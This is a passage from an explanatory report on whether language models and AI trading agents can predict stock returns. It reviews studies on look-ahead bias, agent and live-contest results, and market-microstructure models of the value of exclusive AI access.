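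GPT-4's Sharpe ratio exceeded GPT-3.5's by about 0.9 on headlines that were easy to read but by only 0.3 on difficult ones, so complicated wording does not explain its lead. The lead was larger for press releases than for journalists' articles, possibly because companies write press releases to make themselves look good and GPT-4 was better at correcting for this.

### Forecasting earnings from accounts

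In *Financial Statement Analysis with Large Language Models*, Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2024) tested whether GPT-4 could use numbers alone to predict if a company's earnings would rise or fall the following year. They gave it about 150,000 sets of company accounts from 1968 to 2021. To keep the model from recalling the answers, they removed the companies' names and replaced the years with neutral labels. Their prompt told it to follow the steps of a human analyst by describing the main changes, calculating financial ratios, interpreting them and then making a forecast.

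On the companies that analysts also covered, GPT-4 was right 60% of the time. Analysts' typical forecasts were right 53% of the time when made in the month after the accounts came out, and 57% when made four to six months after. Without the step-by-step instructions, GPT-4 was right only 52% of the time.

Comparison with the analysts' 53% makes GPT-4's 60% look more impressive than it is. Earnings rose in 55.5% of all cases, so always predicting a rise would have beaten the analysts' early forecasts and come within about five percentage points of GPT-4. A small neural network trained on past accounts did as well as GPT-4, scoring 60.5% on the full sample compared with GPT-4's 60.3%.

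GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.5 performed similarly, and both did much better than GPT-3.5. On a random fifth of the data, GPT-4 scored 61.1%, Gemini 1.5 scored 59.2% and GPT-3.5 scored 52.3%, which was worse than always predicting a rise. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 gave opposite forecasts in about 6% of cases, so two competing funds, one using each model, would have received nearly the same forecasts.

Kim and colleagues also simulated buying shares in companies with favourable forecasts and selling short those with unfavourable ones. The strategy earned an alpha of over 12% a year after adjusting for the market, company size and the difference between cheap and expensive shares. It did particularly well among small companies, where trading costs more.

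Bradford Levy's *Caution Ahead* (2024) has since questioned results of this kind, arguing that much of language models' apparent skill in accounting and finance comes from flaws in the tests. Levy found that the models reason poorly with numbers and that commercial models often have information from after the simulated decision, an error called look-ahead bias. Kim and colleagues had tried to rule out this bias. GPT-4 could not guess the company or year from the accounts, and it did about as well on 2023 earnings, which companies reported after its training data ended.

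### What newer models have shown

Newer models can look for information themselves. In *Autonomous Market Intelligence*, Chen and Pu (2026) asked a leading US model about every company in the Russell 1000, an index of about 1,000 of the largest US companies. The model searched the web and rated each share's attractiveness from −5 to +5. They collected the scores overnight before each trading day from April 2025 to January 2026, so the model could not have known the outcomes. They used an ordinary web interface and always chose the latest version of the model.

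Chen and Pu then simulated buying the 20 companies with the highest scores at the market's opening and holding them until the next opening. This portfolio gained about 50% over the period, while the index gained about 26%. The study's text reports an alpha of 18.4 basis points a day and a Sharpe ratio of 2.43, but its tables report 33.4 basis points and 3.23 for the same portfolio. Either set of figures would be exceptional for a real fund. The mismatch may arise because the draft is preliminary and they update their results continuously.

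Costs are a smaller problem here than for the headline strategy because large companies' shares are cheap to trade. The portfolio replaced 57% of its companies each day, but the gap between buying and selling prices averaged only about 1.6 basis points. A big fund would also have to allow for the effect of its own trades on prices.

The short period is a bigger weakness, since Chen and Pu's main estimates rest on 158 trading days. Their portfolios put more money into larger companies, and Broadcom, Nvidia and Microsoft had the highest average scores, so a few technology giants may have produced much of the gain while investors were enthusiastic about AI. The study adjusts for the general performance of growth companies, but that may not fully account for an AI boom.

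The model's skill was also limited to the shares it scored highest. Alpha fell as the portfolio grew from 10 to 100 companies, and companies ranked below about 100th showed almost none. Across all companies, the correlation between the score and the next day's return was 0.00, so the model had no general ability to rank shares. The 20 companies with the lowest scores did not reliably do worse than the market.

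This failure to find losers seems to conflict with Lopez-Lira and Tang's finding that bad news was the main source of profit. Company size is a likely explanation. They found no drift after bad news among the largest third of companies, and the Russell 1000 consists of large companies.

Chen and Pu's work also suggests an advantage for firms that can afford more computing. They queried the model about each of 30 companies roughly 350 times and compared the average scores with the single answers in their main data. The correlation was only 0.63, so a firm that asks many times should get a steadier score from the same model. They did not test whether trading on steadier scores earns more.

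How people use a model also matters. In *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, a working paper from Spain's securities regulator, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity with three kinds of prompt. All four models repeatedly made mistakes, such as relying on outdated or invented information. They could beat the market when people guided and supervised them, and their forecasts were more accurate when based on official company filings.

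The most recent results are less encouraging for traders. *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.6 Luna decided whether to trade shares that had just fallen on bad news. In the main versions of the test, it netted about 4 to 6 basis points when it knew the company's name and less than 2 when it did not, which suggests that memory helped. However, ABFER's *Discussion* of another study notes that a language model's reading of headlines can still predict outcomes after its knowledge cutoff.

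*Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial language models on news about S&P 500 companies. The models' readings of the news had an information coefficient of 0.074 to 0.077 with the overnight price move. That would be excellent if anyone could trade on it at the opening, but prices had already adjusted by then. The readings tracked the first reaction, as GPT-4's had, but did not predict any later drift that traders could exploit in these large companies.

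## Does the predictability survive tests that rule out hindsight?

Some of the predictability survives. A language model's reading of the news can predict returns even in periods its training data do not cover. But in the strictest tests on large US companies, share prices had already adjusted by the time a trader could act at the market's opening, and AI trading agents earned no reliable alpha.

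### How hindsight gets into a test

Researchers usually backtest a trading strategy, which means testing it on past data. A backtest of a language model may measure memory instead of skill, because the training data may include articles about what happened next. On 28 July 2020 Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, and the next day its shares rose by as much as 318%. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, gave Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B only Kodak's name, its ticker symbol and the date 29 July 2020, and asked whether the share price went up or down. The model gave "up" a probability of about 99.99%. If it then rates the headline about the loan as good news, researchers can't tell whether it understood the headline or remembered that the shares rose.

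Researchers often hide company names to keep models from using hindsight, but details such as a drug approval or the number of shops can still give a company away. Dehkordi and colleagues removed names, people, dates and price moves from news items. They then showed commercial models four companies of similar size from the same industry and asked which one the news was about. The models chose correctly in 62% to 74% of cases. Guessing only from how often each company appears in the news would have been right 28% of the time. A model that recognises a company could also recall its returns, though it doesn't necessarily do so.

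Careless timing can also create a false profit. Many backtests match headlines to prices by date, so a headline from 16:05 counts as known at that day's 16:00 close. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) used 2026 data to test a rule of buying a stock for a day after the company beats forecasts or raises its outlook, and selling it short after the opposite. The rule earned 32.0 basis points per trade when headlines were matched by date, but lost 6.7 when the test used exact publication times and traded at the next opening.

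The more strategies a researcher tries, the better the luckiest one looks. If 545 independent strategies have no predictive power and each runs for a year, the best will typically show a Sharpe ratio of about 3. The deflated Sharpe ratio corrects for this by comparing a result with the best one that luck alone would be expected to produce from that many attempts.

Testing a strategy on a second period doesn't rule out hindsight. In an exploratory exercise, Dehkordi and colleagues looked for conditions under which news seemed to predict price moves over the rest of the trading day. Of 75 combinations of a model and a condition, eight worked in two successive quarters of 2025, and trading on them gave Sharpe ratios of up to 6.8 before costs. In the first seven months of 2026, five of the eight predicted the wrong direction, and all eight lost money after costs.

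### Measuring what a model recalls

Gao and colleagues turned their Kodak question into a general test. For each company and day, they asked the model whether the share price rose or fell, gave it no news, and allowed it to answer "unknown". Its recall score is the total probability it gives to the two definite answers:

recall = P(up) + P(down)

They then showed the model a headline, recorded whether it rated the news as good (1), neutral (0) or bad (−1), and estimated this relation:

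next-day return = a × rating + b × recall + c × (rating × recall) + other terms

If c is positive, the ratings predict returns better on days that the model remembers, which suggests that memory is leaking into its forecasts.

The test covered 91,357 Bloomberg headlines from 2012 to 2023. The model's recall score was at least 0.95 in about 23% of cases. A rating one step higher came with a next-day return 0.14 percentage points higher when the model recalled nothing, and 0.30 points higher when it recalled the outcome with certainty. Memory therefore roughly doubled the model's apparent skill in the cases it remembered best.

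Llama 3.3's training data contain little or nothing from after December 2023, its knowledge cutoff. Its recall scores fell to almost zero in 2024, as expected, but its ratings still predicted returns. Each one-step difference in rating corresponded to a 0.44 percentage point difference in returns, with a t-statistic of 6.47, which is far too large to attribute to chance. Gao and colleagues therefore provide the best evidence that a model can predict returns without hindsight.

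This evidence doesn't establish a profit, because it covers only one year and excludes trading costs. Some of the headlines may also report price moves, as "Kodak Triples on Loan" did, so the model could partly be following a trend visible in prices alone.

### A test with the plan fixed in advance

Dehkordi and colleagues tried to close off all these sources of false profit at once. They call their procedure OLIVIA, after the initials of its six safeguards:

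- One-time unblinding. They locked away the share prices for the test period and released them once, to the finished analysis.
- Look-ahead-free inputs. The models saw only information that was public at the moment of each simulated decision.
- Identity masking. They hid company names and measured how often the models recognised the companies anyway.
- Validation-only selection. They chose models and settings on data from 2025.
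- Immutable plan. Before any model read the 2026 news, they recorded a digital fingerprint of the plan and the code, so that nobody could change either unnoticed.
- Audit trail. They logged every variant they tried.

The test covered companies in the S&P 500 from January to July 2026, with 13,748 cases over 140 trading days. It used decision models, which are language models that return probabilities instead of text. Dehkordi and colleagues trained one of these, Laya-Fin, on news and returns from July 2024 to June 2025. They compared it with three commercial models and Laya, the open-weight model they built it from.

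At 9:15 each morning, 15 minutes before the market opened, each model read the news since the previous close. It gave a probability to each of nine outcomes, from a very large fall to a very large rise, and its forecast was their weighted average:

forecast = p₁m₁ + p₂m₂ + … + p₉m₉

Here p is the probability of an outcome and m is its size, from −3.5 to +3.5 times the share's typical daily move. The table shows the forecasts' information coefficients, with each share's move measured relative to the market and its industry.

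| Model | Full day, late 2025 | Full day, 2026 test | Overnight, 2026 test | After the opening, 2026 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya-Fin | 0.065 | 0.020 | 0.015 | 0.010 |
| d1-ultra (commercial) | 0.097 | 0.039 | 0.074 | −0.001 |
| span-02 (commercial) | 0.099 | 0.041 | 0.074 | −0.001 |
| drex-v2.0 (commercial) | 0.075 | 0.044 | 0.077 | 0.002 |
| Laya without extra training | 0.029 | 0.005 | 0.037 | −0.017 |

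Laya-Fin's results looked convincing in two quarters of 2025, with coefficients of 0.055 and 0.065. In the 2026 test, its coefficient fell to 0.020, which could be due to chance, and none of the study's five main hypotheses held for it. The decline came on ordinary days, while on days when a company was due to report earnings, Laya-Fin's coefficient was 0.134, about as high as on such days in 2025.

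The commercial models scored higher on the overnight move than on the rest of the day, even on earnings days, when d1-ultra scored 0.238 overnight and 0.034 afterwards.

The models also failed to identify when the market had reacted too little or too much. d1-ultra classified 5,021 share price moves as too small for the news, but on average these shares had not caught up 20 trading days later. None of the trading strategies in the plan was worth using after costs. The highest Sharpe ratio before costs was 1.88, and it fell to −0.38 at a cost of 10 basis points for each purchase or sale. One strategy stayed positive after costs, but it held only one stock long and one short on a handful of days, and its result was not statistically significant after correction for the number of attempts.

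The commercial models came out in October 2026, so their training data may include the test period. Such exposure would have improved their results, so it cannot explain why they failed after the opening. It might explain some of their success with the overnight move, though probably not much. Laya, which recognised masked companies only 32% of the time, showed the same pattern, and restoring the company names did not noticeably improve d1-ultra's forecasts. Dehkordi and colleagues plan to repeat the test on news from 22 October 2026 onward, by which time every model had been released.

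Seven months is too short to rule out a small advantage. The 95% interval for Laya-Fin's coefficient after the opening runs from −0.014 to 0.037, and a true value near the top of that range could be useful to a trader with very low costs.

### Agents that manage a portfolio

An AI agent can decide how much to buy and when to sell, as well as rate headlines. Wang gave six models simulated accounts of $100,000 and a list of 56 large US companies. After every fifth market close, each model read prices, market indicators and up to three recent headlines per company, then chose its trades. The simulation executed them at the next opening and deducted trading costs. Wang tested the models on the 2020 crash and rebound, the falling market of 2022, and January to November 2026, sometimes with real company names and sometimes with aliases.

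None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha, but a single run is weak evidence because the standard error was typically 7.2 percentage points a year. The average alpha across all the runs is more informative. It was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. In the typical run, 78% of the result came from exposure to the whole market and to broad groups of shares, such as growth companies. When Wang replaced each share in a trade with a random one from the same industry, the agents' choices ranked at the 54th percentile on average, compared with the 50th percentile expected without skill.

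The agents gained little from the headlines. All five models that traded regularly preferred companies with good news, but good news had almost no correlation with the following week's returns. Wang also ran GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash without headlines, and again with headlines about the wrong companies. Neither change measurably changed their returns.

Wang's results also show that it is hard to prove one model trades better than another. With company names hidden, average returns in 2026 ranged from −0.6% for the small Llama 3.2 3B to 8.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, while a fund tracking the S&P 500 gained 12.1%. Two runs of the same model in the same period differed by 5.2 percentage points on average. In the 2020 test, Llama 3.2 3B gained 10.6% and the much more capable GPT-5.6 Luna gained 0.9%.

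Wang's other study, *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training*, tests agents that trade only around major news, using 598 earnings announcements and 409 occasions when a share fell at least 3% on bad news. Before earnings, the agents mostly bought. Buying before every announcement earned an average of 71 basis points each time in 2020 but lost 33 in 2026, and no agent reliably beat that rule. After bad news, Gemini 3.5 Flash bought 96% of the fallen shares when it knew their names, and no agent's picks did better than buying all of them.

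The largest gain came from memory. A Gemini 3.5 Flash agent that reasoned in several steps and was given the companies' names earned 32.6 basis points per announcement before its knowledge cutoff and lost 25.5 after it. With the names hidden, it earned only 1.4 before the cutoff. GPT-5.6 Luna, given only a ticker symbol and dates, correctly guessed the direction of the price reaction to 59.2% of announcements before its cutoff and 53.3% afterwards.

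Remembering past outcomes does not always improve a model's trading. GPT-5.6 Luna's returns around earnings were much the same with and without company names, even though it could recall many of the outcomes. Backtests on old data therefore do not always overstate a model's returns, but researchers have to check each model and task separately.

The cleanest part of the study covers events from July 2026 on, after every model's cutoff. No agent reliably made money there either. But this part includes only 75 announcements and 53 falls, so a model would have had to guess the direction of more than 62.7% of the announcements correctly for a significant result.

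### Contests with live prices

In a live contest, no model can have read about the outcome. The company Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies in its Alpha Arena contest, which lasted just over two weeks and ended in November 2025. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained $2,232 and DeepSeek gained $489, according to Benzinga's *ChatGPT Lost 63% Trying To Trade Crypto*. Claude Sonnet lost $3,081, Grok $4,531, Gemini $5,671 and ChatGPT $6,267. Nof1 said that in early runs the agents had traded too often and lost their small gains to fees.

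In HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World*, ten models competed at trading currencies, precious metals and a share index for six weeks. They included some of the best models on public sale at the time, and each started with $100,000 in April 2026. Qwen gained the most, 9.9%, and DeepSeek lost the most, 15.1%. GPT-5.4 roughly broke even and Claude Opus 4.6 lost money. The school concluded that the models best at reasoning, answering questions or writing code are not necessarily the best traders.

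Contests this short cannot show which model trades best. Over six weeks, even a trader with an excellent Sharpe ratio of 2 would lose money about one time in four. ThinkAdvisor's *Why AI Bots Aren't Ready to Replace Your Fund Manager* (2026) cites a former head of data science at a hedge fund who had not yet seen an AI trading bot with a lasting edge.

Two older live tests suggest that general ability is a poor guide to trading results. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) reports that models' scores on standard tests did not match their results in 50 days of trading. *When Agents Trade* (2025) is more favourable to AI agents, reporting promising decisions over two months. But switching between five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google changed the results less than redesigning the software around them. If the same is true of stronger models, a firm with good software and a public model could do better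 than one that has only early access to a stronger model.

### Trading before the opening

The finding that prices have adjusted by the opening is consistent with some traders profiting from the news earlier, because US shares also trade after the close and from 4:00 in the morning. Suppose a company's shares close at $100, it reports strong results at 16:05, and the shares open the next morning at $104. Someone who read the report correctly and bought at $101 that evening would make $3 a share by the opening.

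To earn that profit, a trader needs a live news feed, a way to trade outside normal hours, and a model that reaches the correct answer before the price adjusts.

Dehkordi and colleagues cannot say how large the opportunity is because they compared the models' 9:15 forecasts with the whole overnight move, some of which had happened by then.

Wang looked more directly at the hours after a headline, using GPT-5.6 Luna to judge whether each headline was good or bad. The sample was the ten companies with the most headlines about earnings and company forecasts in 2026. When these headlines came out outside normal trading hours, the shares moved an average of 1.64% in the expected direction, relative to the market, by the next day's close. Of that move, 0.68 percentage points came within about an hour. A trader who bought or sold after that hour would have earned an average of 0.85% after costs,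 but with only 90 cases this could be chance. Wang had five-minute prices for 38 cases, and these showed no reliable profit from trading sooner.

### Smaller companies, slower research and stronger models

Both tests cover only large companies, whose news many professional traders read at once. Lopez-Lira and Tang found much more drift in small companies. Gao and colleagues' sample of 1,587 companies includes many outside the S&P 500, which could explain why their model still predicted returns in 2024 while Dehkordi and colleagues' models failed after the market opened.

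Other evidence suggests that company size matters less. In *Buy the Rumor, Sell the News*, Kargarzadeh, Khaledian and colleagues (2026) studied 4.57 million articles about roughly 3,000 US companies from 2023 to 2026. Most of the price move came before or on the day of publication. Over the following month, shares in smaller companies seemed to reverse more of that move than shares in larger ones, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for how similar companies performed after neutral news. The sample consists of the most widely covered companies, so it provides little evidence about the smallest ones.

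Kargarzadeh and colleagues found that between 6 and 20 trading days after earnings news, prices moved a further 0.22% in the direction of the news, or 0.11% when they counted only the first report of each story. After news about the wider economy, prices reversed by 0.34%. These effects are small compared with trading costs, but they suggest that prices can take weeks to fully reflect numerical news.

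An analyst might spend a month comparing ten years of filings, reading contracts and forecasting a company's profits. None of these tests gives a model that much time. Wang's portfolio agents received a few headlines per company and replied once per decision, so a strong model's lead in reading very long documents would hardly matter.

The models were also far from the strongest available. Wang used small and mid-size ones, and the decision models cost only a few cents per thousand decisions. Neither author tested Fable 5 or any restricted model. That these cheaper models failed does not show how often a stronger one would find something other traders had missed.

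The contests and agent tests also provide little evidence about specialist trading firms, because they cover only the approach of asking a chatbot which shares will rise. *ChatGPT Can’t Pick the Stocks* (Levine, 2026) distinguishes this from training a model on historical prices, which is roughly what quantitative hedge funds do.

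## What is an exclusive signal worth?

In the standard economic model of informed trading, a trader who is the only one to know what a share is worth earns about 17 times as much as each of ten traders who all know it. A stronger AI model would rarely give its user knowledge that complete or exclusive, but a trader can still earn more from a little knowledge that no one else has than from a lot of knowledge that many competitors share.

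### Why information pays at all

Perfectly accurate prices would leave no reward for the research that makes them accurate. Grossman and Stiglitz resolve this paradox in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* with a model in which prices reflect only part of what informed traders know.

Traders can pay to learn something about a share's future return, or save the money and learn what they can from its price. The price is an imperfect guide because it also moves when the supply of shares changes for unrelated reasons. Traders keep buying the information until it is worth no more than it costs. Ignoring interest, that happens when:

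cost of information = (1/2a) × ln(V₁ / V₂)

Here a is the traders' aversion to risk, V₁ is the variance of the return for a trader who sees only the price, and V₂ is the variance for a trader who has also bought the information. If the price fully revealed the information, the two variances would be equal and the information would be worth nothing. Shimao's formula for the value of extra computation has the same form.

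Information loses value as more traders buy it, because market prices come to reflect more of it and each informed trader has fewer uninformed traders to profit from. If an AI company sells a model cheaply to everyone, the profit from using it should therefore fall towards its cost. If the company restricts the model, other traders cannot buy it, and the profit can stay well above the cost.

### One informed trader or many

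Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, worked out how much an informed trader can earn when large orders move the price. The model has a trader who knows the share's true value v, noise traders who buy and sell at random, and market makers who see only the total of all orders. The market makers cannot tell who is informed, so they raise the price in proportion to net buying:

p = p₀ + λ(x + u)

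Here p₀ is the starting price, x is the informed trader's order, u is the noise traders' order and λ is the price rise per share bought. The informed trader expects to earn (v − p₀ − λx) on each of x shares. Buying more shares raises the price of all of them, so the most profitable order is x = (v − p₀)/(2λ), which on average moves the price halfway to the true value v.

Competition forces market makers to set the price at their best estimate of the share's value, given the total order. This requires λ = σ_v/(2σ_u), where σ_v is the standard deviation of that value and σ_u is the standard deviation of the noise traders' orders. The informed trader's average profit is then 0.5 σ_u σ_v. It doubles if noise trading doubles, because the trader can hide a larger order.

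Suppose σ_v is $1 and σ_u is one million shares. If the share is worth $1 more than its price, the informed trader buys a million shares, raises the price by 50 cents and earns $500,000.

Now suppose N traders know the value. Each takes the others' orders into account and buys (v − p₀)/((N + 1)λ) shares. Together they move the price N/(N + 1) of the way to the true value, and each earns on average:

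σ_u σ_v / (√N (N + 1))

With ten traders, each earns about 0.029 σ_u σ_v, or $28,700 in the example. Their combined profit is $287,000, well below the $500,000 that one trader would earn, because their orders push the price 91% of the way to the true value. Even if only a second trader learns the value, the first trader's profit falls by more than half, to $236,000.

### A small exclusive addition

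A stronger model is more likely to give its user some information beyond what competitors know than to reveal a share's whole value. Suppose the true value differs from the current price by A + B, where A and B are independent. All N traders learn A, perhaps by reading a company's results with public AI models. One favoured trader also learns B from a restricted model. This example is original, but it is a special case of the general solution for Kyle's one-period model derived in *Strategic Trading in Informationally Complex Environments* (Lambert, Ostrovsky and Panov, 2017).

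1. Ordinary traders expect B to be zero on average, so they trade only on A. Each buys A/((N + 1)λ) shares, as before.
2. The favoured trader places the same order on A. Nobody else competes over B, so this trader adds the order of a lone informed trader, B/2λ.
3. Market makers set λ equal to the covariance between the total order and the value, divided by the variance of the total order. Substituting the orders from the first two steps gives λ²σ_u² = σ_A² N/(N + 1)² + σ_B²/4.
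4. On A, the price stops A/(N + 1) short of the true value. Multiplying this margin by the order gives each trader an average profit of σ_A²/((N + 1)²λ).
5. On B, the favoured trader has a margin of B/2 on B/2λ shares, and so earns an additional σ_B²/4λ.

The favoured trader's total is therefore [σ_A²/(N + 1)² + σ_B²/4]/λ. The table gives average profits for 100 traders when B accounts for 1% of the variance in value (σ_A² = 0.99 and σ_B² = 0.01), again with σ_u at one million shares.

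| Who knows B | Profit of each trader who knows B | Profit of each other trader |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | $985 |
| One trader | $23,500 | $880 |
| Two traders | $11,100 | $890 |
| All 100 traders | $990 | – |

The favoured trader earns about 27 times as much as each of the others. If a second firm gets an equally good model, the favoured trader's profit falls by more than half, and if everyone gets one, it almost disappears.

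The multiple of 27 depends heavily on the number of competitors, because 100 traders compete away nearly all the profit on A. With ten traders instead of 100, the favoured trader would earn only 1.3 times as much as each of the others. As the number of ordinary traders grows without limit, their profits approach zero and the favoured trader's approaches $50,000. This fits Lambert and colleagues' general result that the price reflects information held by very many traders as if the market makers had seen it themselves, while traders with scarce information continue to profit.

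B explains one percent of the variance in the share's value, which means its correlation with that value is 0.1. Zhang, Guo and Cao would call a stock-picking model with that correlation "stellar". With a correlation of 0.05, the favoured trader would earn about $7,100, or seven times as much as each of the others.

*The Value of Information* (Kadan and Manela, 2026) uses price changes and order flow to estimate that informed traders together earn about $3.5 million a year from the average US stock. The favoured trader in the example takes 21% of all informed profits, which would be about $750,000 a year per stock. This is only a rough indication of scale, because the 21% comes from invented numbers, but it suggests that a firm would need to use its advantage in many stocks to earn a large sum.

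Information also seems to be worth more in large companies, according to *Liquidity and the strategic value of information*, which estimates its value from the ratio of a share's variance to the price impact of trades. Lopez-Lira and Tang, by contrast, found that prices drifted most after news about small companies. The two findings are compatible because small companies' prices may contain larger mistakes, while a trader can place much larger orders in big companies before moving the price. The liquidity study also finds that information is worth more in crises, with the sharpest spikes in 2008 and at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic.

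### When knowing more is worse

Lambert and colleagues prove that a trader who knows everything a competitor knows, and more, earns at least as much as that competitor. But they give an example in which a trader would have been better off knowing less.

One trader knows a share's exact value and earns 0.388 on average, in units of σ_u σ_v. A competitor sees the value with an error and earns 0.086. If the first trader also learns the competitor's error, it can profit by trading against that error, which cancels half of it. Mistakes then cost the competitor less, so the competitor trades more aggressively. Market makers respond by making the price more sensitive to orders. The competitor's profit rises by a third, to 0.114, and the first trader's falls to 0.372.

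A firm with a restricted model could easily be in this position, since it can also run the public model and see what its competitors are likely to get wrong. But the loss arises only because the competitor and the market makers know what the first trader has learned, so a firm that kept its knowledge secret could avoid it.

### How repeated trading changes the result

Traders can usually place many orders before their private information becomes public. Kyle shows that a lone informed trader spreads purchases over time, so that each one reveals only a little of the information. When trading is continuous, the price absorbs the information at a steady rate and fully reflects it only at the end of trading.

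Competition can eliminate this patience. *Long-Lived Private Information and Imperfect Competition* (Holden and Subrahmanyam, 1992) shows that when several traders have the same information, they race to trade on it. As the time between trades shrinks towards zero, the price reflects that information immediately.

Traders with different signals behave more cautiously. *Price and information dynamics in financial markets* (Vives, 2009) argues that large orders can reveal more to informed competitors than to market makers, so each trader may wait for the others to move first. *Imperfect Competition among Informed Traders* (Back, Cao and Willard, 2000) analyzes continuous trading with imperfectly correlated signals and finds that, from some point onwards, prices contain less information than they would if one trader had all the signals. So much private information remains near the end of trading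 that the market becomes almost impossible to trade in.

An AI advantage may therefore last longer after a competitor gets a new model if the two models interpret the news differently. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 gave opposite earnings forecasts in only about 6% of cases. Two funds whose models disagree this rarely would probably compete for the same trades, while funds whose models detect different signals could both profit for longer.

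*Strategic Trading with Asymmetrically Informed Traders and Long-Lived Information* (Foster and Viswanathan, 1994) offers the theory closest to tiered access. In its model, one trader knows everything a second trader knows and more. Both trade heavily on their shared information at first. The better-informed trader holds back on the extra information, because using it early would help the other trader infer it, and trades on it more heavily when few trading rounds remain. A firm with a restricted model might likewise trade on the obvious reading of a report at once and on the model's deeper reading over days.

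Some firms have reason not to wait, however. Holden and Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Risk aversion, imperfect competition, and long-lived information*, find that even a lone informed trader trades quickly if risk-averse. Vives describes a model by Chau and Vayanos in which a trader who receives new information every period also uses it quickly. A fund whose AI model reads new reports every day is in a similar position, which suggests that prices would soon reflect its knowledge even if it had no competitors.

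### How good does a model have to be?

In Kyle's model, informed traders know facts that others lack. In Lopez-Lira and Tang's theory for language models, everyone sees the same news but some understand more of it.

Attentive traders grasp much of the news immediately, while inattentive traders grasp part of it immediately and the rest later. The price just after the news is an average of the two groups' estimates, weighted by each group's size and its members' confidence. The price therefore reacts too little at first and then drifts.

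Suppose attentive traders think some news justifies a $10 rise in a share's price, inattentive traders at first see only $4 of it, and the price rises by $7. If a language model estimates the effect at $8, it will rate the share as cheap, and a trader who follows it will profit as the total rise reaches $10. If the model estimates only $6, it will rate the share as expensive, and a trader who follows it will sell just before the price rises further. A trader can therefore lose money by following a model that estimates the effect less accurately than the market does, even if the model correctly classifies the news as good.

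This is why a model has to pass a threshold of capability to be of use to a trader. Lopez-Lira and Tang write the expected profit as:

expected profit = E[τ(m − p)(f − p)]/a

Here m is the language model's estimate of the share's value, p is the price just after the news, f is the attentive traders' estimate, τ is the precision of the model's forecast, and a is risk aversion. The profit is positive if the model's estimate and the attentive traders' estimate are usually on the same side of the price.

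The threshold is higher where more traders are attentive or where either group understands more of the news. This fits with cheap models failing to predict the prices of large companies after the market opened. The threshold should also rise as competitors adopt better AI, so a model that is profitable this year could be unprofitable next year without getting worse.

The formula also points to a limit on how much a trader can earn quickly from a very strong model. The price drifts towards what attentive traders believe rather than what the strongest model has found. If the model finds something even the best human analysts miss, its user may have to hold the shares until the company's results confirm the finding.

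That formula assumes that trades on the language model's signals don't affect the price. Lopez-Lira and Tang also consider what happens when inattentive traders adopt a model that reads news better than they do. Prices become more accurate as more of them adopt it or as the model improves. If all of them use a model as capable as the attentive traders, the drift disappears. Short of that, a larger model does not always predict returns better, because its users' trades move the price.

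Lopez-Lira and Tang also consider attentive traders who all switch to a model that is better than they are, which again makes prices more accurate. Tiered access is different because only some sophisticated firms have the better model. They discuss this partial adoption briefly and conclude that it also tends to make markets more efficient. The traders they consider ignore the effect of their own orders on the price, so Kyle's model is the better guide to what a large firm with exclusive access could earn.

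### What the models leave out

Kyle's traders pay no commissions or fees, and even small costs change the results. If the share in the 100-trader example costs $100, the favoured trader's average order is about $37 million. Kirtac's charge of 5 basis points on each purchase or sale would total $37,000 for buying and later selling, which is more than the $23,500 profit. That charge may be too high here, because Kyle's model already includes the order's effect on the price. At 1 basis point each way, the trader would keep about $16,000. Traders could also reduce costs by trading only on their strongest signals.

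Limits on trade size matter most to a lone informed trader, whose typical order in Kyle's model is as large as the noise traders' combined order. A fund limited to 10% of a day's trading could place only a fraction of that order. *Trading constraints in continuous-time Kyle models* (2022) develops a version of the model with such limits.

Kyle also assumes that everyone knows how much noise trading there is and how good the informed trader's information is. Hong and Rady (2000), in *Strategic Trading And Learning About Liquidity*, drop the first assumption, so informed traders must learn how large an order the market can absorb. *Strategic trading and unobservable information* drops the second by letting a trader acquire information without others noticing. Secrecy would help a firm with early access to a model. If market makers in the 100-trader example did not know that anyone had learned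 B, they would make the price less sensitive to orders, and the favoured trader would earn about $26,400 instead of $23,500.

For AI trading, the most important thing Kyle's model leaves out is doubt about whether a signal is real. The informed trader in Kyle's model knows that B is true, but a language model may have invented the signal, or the firm may have found it in a flawed backtest. A trader who places the full order on a worthless signal pushes the price away from the asset's value and loses σ_B²/4λ on average, as much as a real signal would have earned. The full order therefore makes money on average only if the signal is more likely to be real than not.

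A cautious trader can multiply the order size by q, the probability that the signal is real. If market makers do not change how they set prices, the expected profit is then q² times what the trader would earn from a signal known to be real. When q is 0.5, the exclusive part of the favoured trader's profit falls from about $22,600 to $5,700.

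## How fast does an advantage fade?

Trading signals that many investors can find have typically lost about half their strength over one to several years. Exclusive leads in AI have lasted only weeks or months. A firm with a restricted model would therefore probably lose its advantage when competitors got an equally good model, well before the mispricings it detects stopped occurring.

### Published predictors of returns

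The longest record of how trading advantages fade comes from academic research. Finance researchers have found many company characteristics, such as a low share price relative to sales, that tend to precede higher returns. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) reconstructed 97 of these predictors from 80 studies. For most predictors, they simulated buying the fifth of shares with the highest predicted returns and selling short the fifth with the lowest. They then compared returns during the period the original study covered, between the end of that period and the study's publication, and after publication.

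The average predictor earned 0.58% a month in the original data. Compared with that, it earned 26% less between the end of the data and publication, and 58% less after publication.

The gap between the end of the original data and publication averaged 56 months, which lets McLean and Pontiff separate the effect of luck from the effect of investors learning about a predictor. A pattern found by chance should stop working as soon as the original data end, whether or not anyone has read the study. Luck can therefore explain a fall of at most 26%, and perhaps less, because some traders see studies before journals publish them. McLean and Pontiff attribute at least the other 32 percentage points to investors who learned of the predictor and traded on it.

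To separate the effect of publication from a general rise in market efficiency, McLean and Pontiff compared published predictors with not-yet-published ones in the same months. They still found that returns fell 53% after publication. Predictors also kept more of their returns where trading was expensive or risky, which is consistent with competition eroding those returns.

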